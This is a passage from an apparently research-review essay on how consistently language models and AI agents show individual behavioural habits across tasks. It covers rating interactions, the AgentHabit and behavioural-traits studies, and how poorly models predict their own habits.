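A model's own interactions predicted its behaviour better than other models' interactions did. The specificity ratio, which divides the R² from the model's own interactions by the average R² from other models', ranged from 1.74 to 3.43 across the ten models. For the unadjusted ratings it was only 1.16 to 1.49, because the models rated most words similarly and so other models' ratings were nearly as useful.

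This result makes it unlikely that the interactions arise only because models differ in how much they use the ends of the scale. If they did, each model's interactions would be a stretched or shrunken copy of the same shared ratings. Another model's interactions would then predict just as well as the model's own, and the ratio would be close to 1.

The pattern probably arises partly because models interpret some words differently. A model that interprets "bass" as a fish will rate its taste, sound and excitement differently from one that interprets it as a guitar. This difference would be real and lasting, though it may not be what people mean by character.

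The ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, since it would be 3 whether the two R² values were 0.60 and 0.20 or 0.03 and 0.01. The regression also needs the model's ratings of the same word on 13 other scales, so it doesn't predict behaviour in new situations in the usual sense. This is like predicting how angry someone was at a funeral from how sad, bored and anxious they were there. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the interactions predict anything a model does outside such ratings.

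### Longer tasks

Researchers have begun to look for habits that AI agents carry from one task to another. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed records of 80 models working on 12 types of task, such as software engineering and research. They measured 318 features of each record, such as how often the agent stated a plan or wrote "we", and adjusted them for the average effects of the task and the surrounding software.

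For 179 features, a model's average within one type of task was reliable, meaning that two random halves of its records gave similar results. Only 118 of these also met the criterion for consistency across types of task. On the other 61, the order of the models changed too much from one type to the next. Those 61 are good candidates for large interactions, but the study discards them because its aim is to find general traits.

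Even the features it keeps may contain a lot of interaction, because they needed an average correlation of only 0.3 between types of task. If a feature has a reliability of 0.8 within a type of task and a correlation of 0.3 between types, roughly 30% of the variance in the models' averages on it comes from a general tendency, 50% from interaction and 20% from noise.

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with three runs of each. An AI judge classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, including when the agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. They built a profile of each model from a random tenth of the tasks and compared it with each model's profile from the remaining tasks. The closest match was the same model 80% of the time, against about 6% by chance.

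This is strong evidence that a model's general habits extend to new tasks. But each profile averages over tasks, so it contains little information about the interaction. A model that usually asks questions but never when planning a trip would have almost the same profile as one that asks slightly less often on every task.

Asking the models about themselves was much less successful. On average, the behaviour a model described as typical was its most common one for 51% of the aspects, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues compared agents' habits with their answers to a personality questionnaire and found a correlation of 0.07 between reported extraversion and energetic language. If models can't reliably describe their general habits, it seems unlikely that a questionnaire would reveal exceptions to them.

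*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares self-prediction with a method closer to the videos of instructors. One AI model turns the description of a situation into concrete scenarios, the tested model acts in them, and another model records whether the tested model took the action in question. This method doesn't require a list of features, and running each scenario several times would show whether a model's unusual response recurs. The forecast still depends on how closely the scenarios resemble the real task.

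None of these studies estimates an interaction from short prompts and tests whether it predicts behaviour in longer tasks. The tasks in *AgentHabit* would suit such a test, since every model attempted all of them three times. A researcher could use short prompts to estimate how each model reacts to task features such as missing information or conflicting requirements, and then forecast which of the 86 tasks would bring out unusual behaviour in that model.
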